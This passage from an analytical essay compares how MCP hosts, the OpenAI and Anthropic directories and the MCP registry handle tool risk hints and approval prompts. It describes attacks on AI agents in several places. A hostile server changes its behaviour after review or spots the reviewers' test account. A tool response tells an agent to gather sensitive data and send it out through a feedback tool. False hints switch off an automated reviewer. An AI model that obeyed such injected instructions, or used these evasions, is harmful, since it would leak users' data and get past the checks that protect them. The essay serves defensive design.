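Replacing 0.5 with Anthropic's 13.6% cuts the careless term from 0.027 to about 0.007. The hostile term then exceeds it once the hostile share passes 0.07%. But a tired user is also less likely to catch a hostile author. If fatigue reduces both chances in the same proportion, the terms are still equal at a hostile share of 0.27%, and believing hints does less harm overall because the prompts were stopping so little. None of these studies tested a hostile tool with an innocent name, so *qm* is still a guess. It is probably below 13.6% for tired developers,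 since the command in Anthropic's experiment was openly dangerous.

### Whether fewer prompts would get better answers

The main argument for trusting hints is that if a host skips prompts for harmless tools, users might answer the remaining prompts more carefully. The formula leaves this effect out because it assumes that users are equally attentive under both rules.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose users of a host that always asks grow so tired of prompts that they refuse only 5% of harmful calls, while users of a host that believes hints refuse 17% of the harmful calls they are asked about. If all authors are honest, the first host stops five harmful calls in 100. The second lets through the 5.4 with falsely reassuring hints and stops 17% of the other 94.6, or about 16. Believing hints would then prevent roughly three times as many accidents. If users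 also refuse 5% of hostile calls when the host always asks, and a hostile call does a hundred times as much harm as an accidental one, always asking prevents more harm only when hostile authors are behind more than about 2% of harmful calls.

Hints probably could not deliver this improvement today. For the harmless tools that Yao and colleagues counted, a user who would answer 60 prompts from a host that always asks would still answer about 50 from one that trusts hints. That reduction is probably too small to restore users' attention. Honest authors would first have to add the hints they have left out.

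Yan also found no sign that showing people fewer prompts makes them stricter. In one group, a model approved eight routine actions, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and participants may have relaxed because they knew a model was also checking.

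Hosts can also reduce prompts by keeping actions inside a sandbox. In OpenAI's example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions needed no approval for this reason. That saved far more prompts than hints would and didn't depend on any author's honesty. But a sandbox on the user's computer can't contain a remote server, so a host still needs another way to decide when remote tools need approval.

Increasingly, another model decides whether to allow a tool call. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews calls to outside tools and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the tester experiment and performed no worse in long sessions. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar rate, 90.3%, for OpenAI's reviewer on artificial cases in which an agent oversteps its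 task.

A false hint does more harm if it switches off an automated reviewer like this one instead of a tired user's check. Raising *qc* from 0.5 to 0.89 increases the careless term from 0.027 to 0.048. This is a concern in Codex CLI because its reviewer sees only the calls that need approval, so it doesn't see calls to a tool wrongly marked read-only. Skipping the check also has less benefit, because an automated reviewer uses some computing time but none of the user's attention.

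## App directories that require hints and check them

OpenAI and Anthropic both require hints from authors who want to list a tool server in their app directories. This prevents missing hints, the most common fault among tool servers generally, and careless authors also learn about some of their other mistakes during review. Malicious authors can behave well during review and change the server's code afterwards, though they risk losing their listing.

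### Which hints authors must declare

OpenAI's directory serves both ChatGPT and Codex. Its entries, called plugins, can include remote MCP servers. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false. They don't require `idempotentHint`.

Anthropic's directory policy requires "all applicable annotations", in particular `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `title`. In its checklist for authors, Anthropic asks for a title on every tool, plus `readOnlyHint: true` if the tool only reads data or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. In Claude, tools marked read-only can run without a confirmation prompt for each call, while tools marked destructive always trigger one.

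OpenAI's definitions settle some questions that MCP leaves open. An honest author could read MCP's definition and mark `send_message` as non-destructive, since it deletes nothing, but OpenAI counts sending a message as destructive if nobody can unsend it. OpenAI also asks for `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that does damage only in certain modes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't quite agree, though. OpenAI tells authors to mark a purely additive tool such as `add_note` as non-destructive, while Anthropic's checklist leaves unclear whether adding a note counts as modifying data. A server in both directories normally sends the same hints to both.

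Both companies also reject tools that are too general for any hint to fit. Anthropic rejects catch-all tools that accept both reading and writing HTTP methods, and OpenAI forbids generic tools that give access to operations its reviewers never saw individually. This is a sensible rule, but Anthropic's version sorts operations by HTTP method. A tool that sends only GET requests would pass that test even if the service behind it deletes things in response to GET, as Backpack did in 2005.

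### What reviewers test

When an author submits a server to OpenAI, the submission portal reads the hints from the server, and the author can't override them with an explanation. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* give the example of a tool that declares `readOnlyHint: false` although its author describes it as "functionally read-only". The author has to correct the hint on the server and have OpenAI scan it again. Review can therefore correct hints that overstate a tool's risk as well as hints that understate it.

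OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also asks the author for testing material: five prompts that the plugin should handle, three that it should not act on, a video and, if users have to sign in, a test account with sample data. OpenAI may run automated scans or review the plugin manually. OpenAI can reject the submission if the hints don't seem to match what a tool does. The author can then fix the problem or appeal.

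Anthropic's portal flags tools without titles or hints, and the server's author must confirm that they have run every tool. After an automatic scan, the server appears by default in the directory as a "Community" connector. Anthropic may later choose a particularly useful connector for "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool.

But the label doesn't change how the tools run, so a Community connector's read-only hint can remove a prompt even if nobody at Anthropic has ever called the tool. Before users connect a Community connector, Claude warns them that it hasn't had an in-depth review. Anthropic also cautions that even Verified status "isn't a security audit" and advises users to connect only to developers they trust. Users still have to decide whom to trust, a question that MCP's rule about trusted servers also leaves open.

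A functional test is better at finding broken tools than false hints. Suppose `list_notes` is marked read-only but also deletes notes more than a year old, because its author added a clean-up step and forgot about it. A reviewer calls it on a test account where every note was written last week. The tool returns the correct list and deletes nothing, so it passes. To find the mistake, the reviewer would need old notes in the account and a reason to count them afterwards.

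### What happens after a server is listed

OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares its tools with the approved definitions. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the author changes a description, an input schema or a hint, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. For example, if a hostile author switches `delete_note` to `readOnlyHint: true` a month after listing, the false hint doesn't reach users until it passes the checks.

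OpenAI used to be stricter. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to a tool description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT and was told that the change needed a new version and another review.

Anthropic lets authors change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. Its policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews", but in July 2026 Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools at the next connection. Anthropic has since dropped that wording, but authors still only have to deploy the change. However, a reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the directory page.

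Neither company blocks or delays changes to the server's code. OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and calls go to the live server.

### The official registry

MCP's own registry neither requires risk hints nor checks them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers prove they control a GitHub account or a web domain, and that the registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users of the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities.

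*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) confirms that admission involves no code review, security audit or malware scan, and warns that users may mistake a listing for a sign of vetting.

| | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory | MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required hints | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `openWorldHint` | `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`, plus a title | None |
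| Who can publish | A verified person or business | Anyone on a paid Claude plan, with some limits inside organisations | Anyone with a GitHub account or domain |
| Tests before listing | Scans and possibly manual review | A scan, with tool tests only for Verified status | None of the tools |
| A hint changes later | Users keep the old one until checks pass | No resubmission | No record |
| The code changes later | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | No check |

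### Careless authors

Directories help careless authors most when the mistake is a missing hint, because software can detect that perfectly. In an undated list of common questions, Anthropic attributes 30% of its rejections to missing hints. The figure seems to predate the current portal, which flags tools without hints before submission, so the share may well be lower now. OpenAI's *Plugins*, a copy of its documentation from August 2026, calls incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection" but gives no number. Neither statement includes the number of false hints that get past review.

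Anthropic's example of a correct tool puts `readOnlyHint` directly beside the tool's name, but in MCP the hint belongs inside the `annotations` object. A careless author who copied the example would publish a tool with no usable hint. The portal should now catch this mistake.

Requiring a value can also make things worse, because an author who must choose true or false to get past a form may guess. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a developer complained that OpenAI's form kept rejecting a server whose hints all seemed to be present. The example tool in the complaint had all three required hints set to `false`. Those values may be right for that tool, but an author in a hurry could easily enter them for every tool. Under Codex CLI's default rule, all of those tools would then run without a prompt, whereas leaving the hints out would have kept the prompt.

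OpenAI used to have a useful safeguard against guessing. Its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that authors had to explain their hints before they could submit, and the August documentation still asked for a detailed justification of each one. An author who had to explain why `delete_note` was marked read-only would probably notice the mistake. The current guidelines no longer require these explanations.

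### Expedient authors

Anthropic's prompt rules give expedient authors a clear reason to lie, but review gives them a reason not to. A shop that marks `finalizeCart` as read-only risks rejection, because a reviewer can see the contradiction without running anything. If the shop's other tools are in order, the false hint alone would delay the whole listing, which is worse for the shop than having its customers see one more prompt.

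The deterrent is weaker where the rules are vague. Under OpenAI's review requirements, a tool that writes logs is not read-only. Read strictly, this rule would cover almost any online service. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower, and mention changes to external state and saved files. An author who wants to avoid prompts can choose the narrower reading and defend it in an appeal.

Still, these authors have more to fear than the websites that sent false P3P policies, because only a regulator or a court could punish those websites. Under Anthropic's directory terms, a developer warrants that the software complies with the directory policy, which requires descriptions to match what tools do. OpenAI can remove a plugin at any time and for any reason. Neither company has to prove that a false hint hurt somebody before it acts.

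### Hostile authors

A hostile author can pass review with an honest hint and change the tool's behavior later. Suppose the author lists a `search_notes` tool that only searches, and correctly marks it read-only. A month later, the author changes the code so that each search also deletes the notes it finds. The name, description and hints stay the same, so OpenAI's daily comparison finds no change to hold back, even though the read-only hint is now false. The backdoor in postmark-mcp arrived in much the same way, through a later change to the code alone.

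The author may not have to wait. If a server requires a login, the author supplies the reviewers' test account, so the server can recognise that account and behave properly whenever reviewers use it.

OpenAI's stored definitions block some of the other attacks. The Deadbugz server swapped its tool descriptions after three calls, but ChatGPT would have kept using the approved ones. An author who later wanted the user's card number couldn't add an input field for it without another check. But OpenAI lets authors change what a tool returns without a scan, so a server whose definitions are all accurate could still send the agent malicious instructions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a working demonstration in which a remote server's tool response told the agent to collect sensitive information and send it back through a tool called `send_feedback`.

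Review adds consequences for the publisher when someone discovers the attack. OpenAI verifies the publisher's identity, shows the verified name in the directory, and may remove a publisher for misrepresentation or hidden behaviour. A publisher must submit a new plugin to move the server to a different domain. The person behind postmark-mcp could delete the package and disappear, but someone removed from OpenAI's directory would need another verified identity to return. Anthropic asks for a paid plan and verified contact details, which are easier to replace.

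The risk to a publisher's reputation is a strong deterrent for a company with customers, but it hardly deters a criminal using stolen identity documents. Nor does it deter an intruder who breaks into an honest author's server, because the reputation at risk is the author's. A listing also helps attackers by making a server easier to find and more reassuring to install. A patient attacker might run an honest service until enough people use it, then attack them.

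The directories' other rules may protect users more than their checks on hints do. Both companies ban tools that transfer money, and OpenAI forbids plugins from collecting card numbers or passwords. OpenAI also refuses unofficial connectors to other companies' services, a rule that alone would have justified rejecting postmark-mcp.

### Cost, coverage and the directory's owner

Developers complain about the burden of review, with some justification. OpenAI won't estimate how long a review takes, and in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* a developer tries to work out from a general rejection notice whether `idempotentHint` was also required. Both companies have made listing easier, OpenAI by dropping the explanations and Anthropic by listing servers before any person has tested them. OpenAI's automated checks run every day, so they are arguably better than a single careful review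 at catching changed definitions. But with less human attention, more hints that were false from the start probably get through.

Coverage is the more serious problem. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory on 19 June 2026. That is less than 2% of the number in MCP's registry two months later, though listed connectors may well account for a much larger share of use. Users can also add an unlisted server by its address, and Anthropic lets any author create a link that opens the dialog for adding a server with the name and address already filled in. A hostile author who expects to fail review can send people that link instead of submitting the server. A host could respond by ignoring reassuring hints from unlisted servers.

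OpenAI makes authors correct the hint on the server, so every other host that connects to that server gets the corrected hint too.

The last objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic each run both the directory and the host. OpenAI accepts only plugins that do something its products can't already do, so it can refuse an honest author whose hints are all correct for competing with ChatGPT. Appeals go to the company that made the decision. Excluded authors can still reach users through custom connections, so they lose visibility more than access. Both companies also have a good reason to care whether hints are true, because their own users lose the notes when a hint is false.
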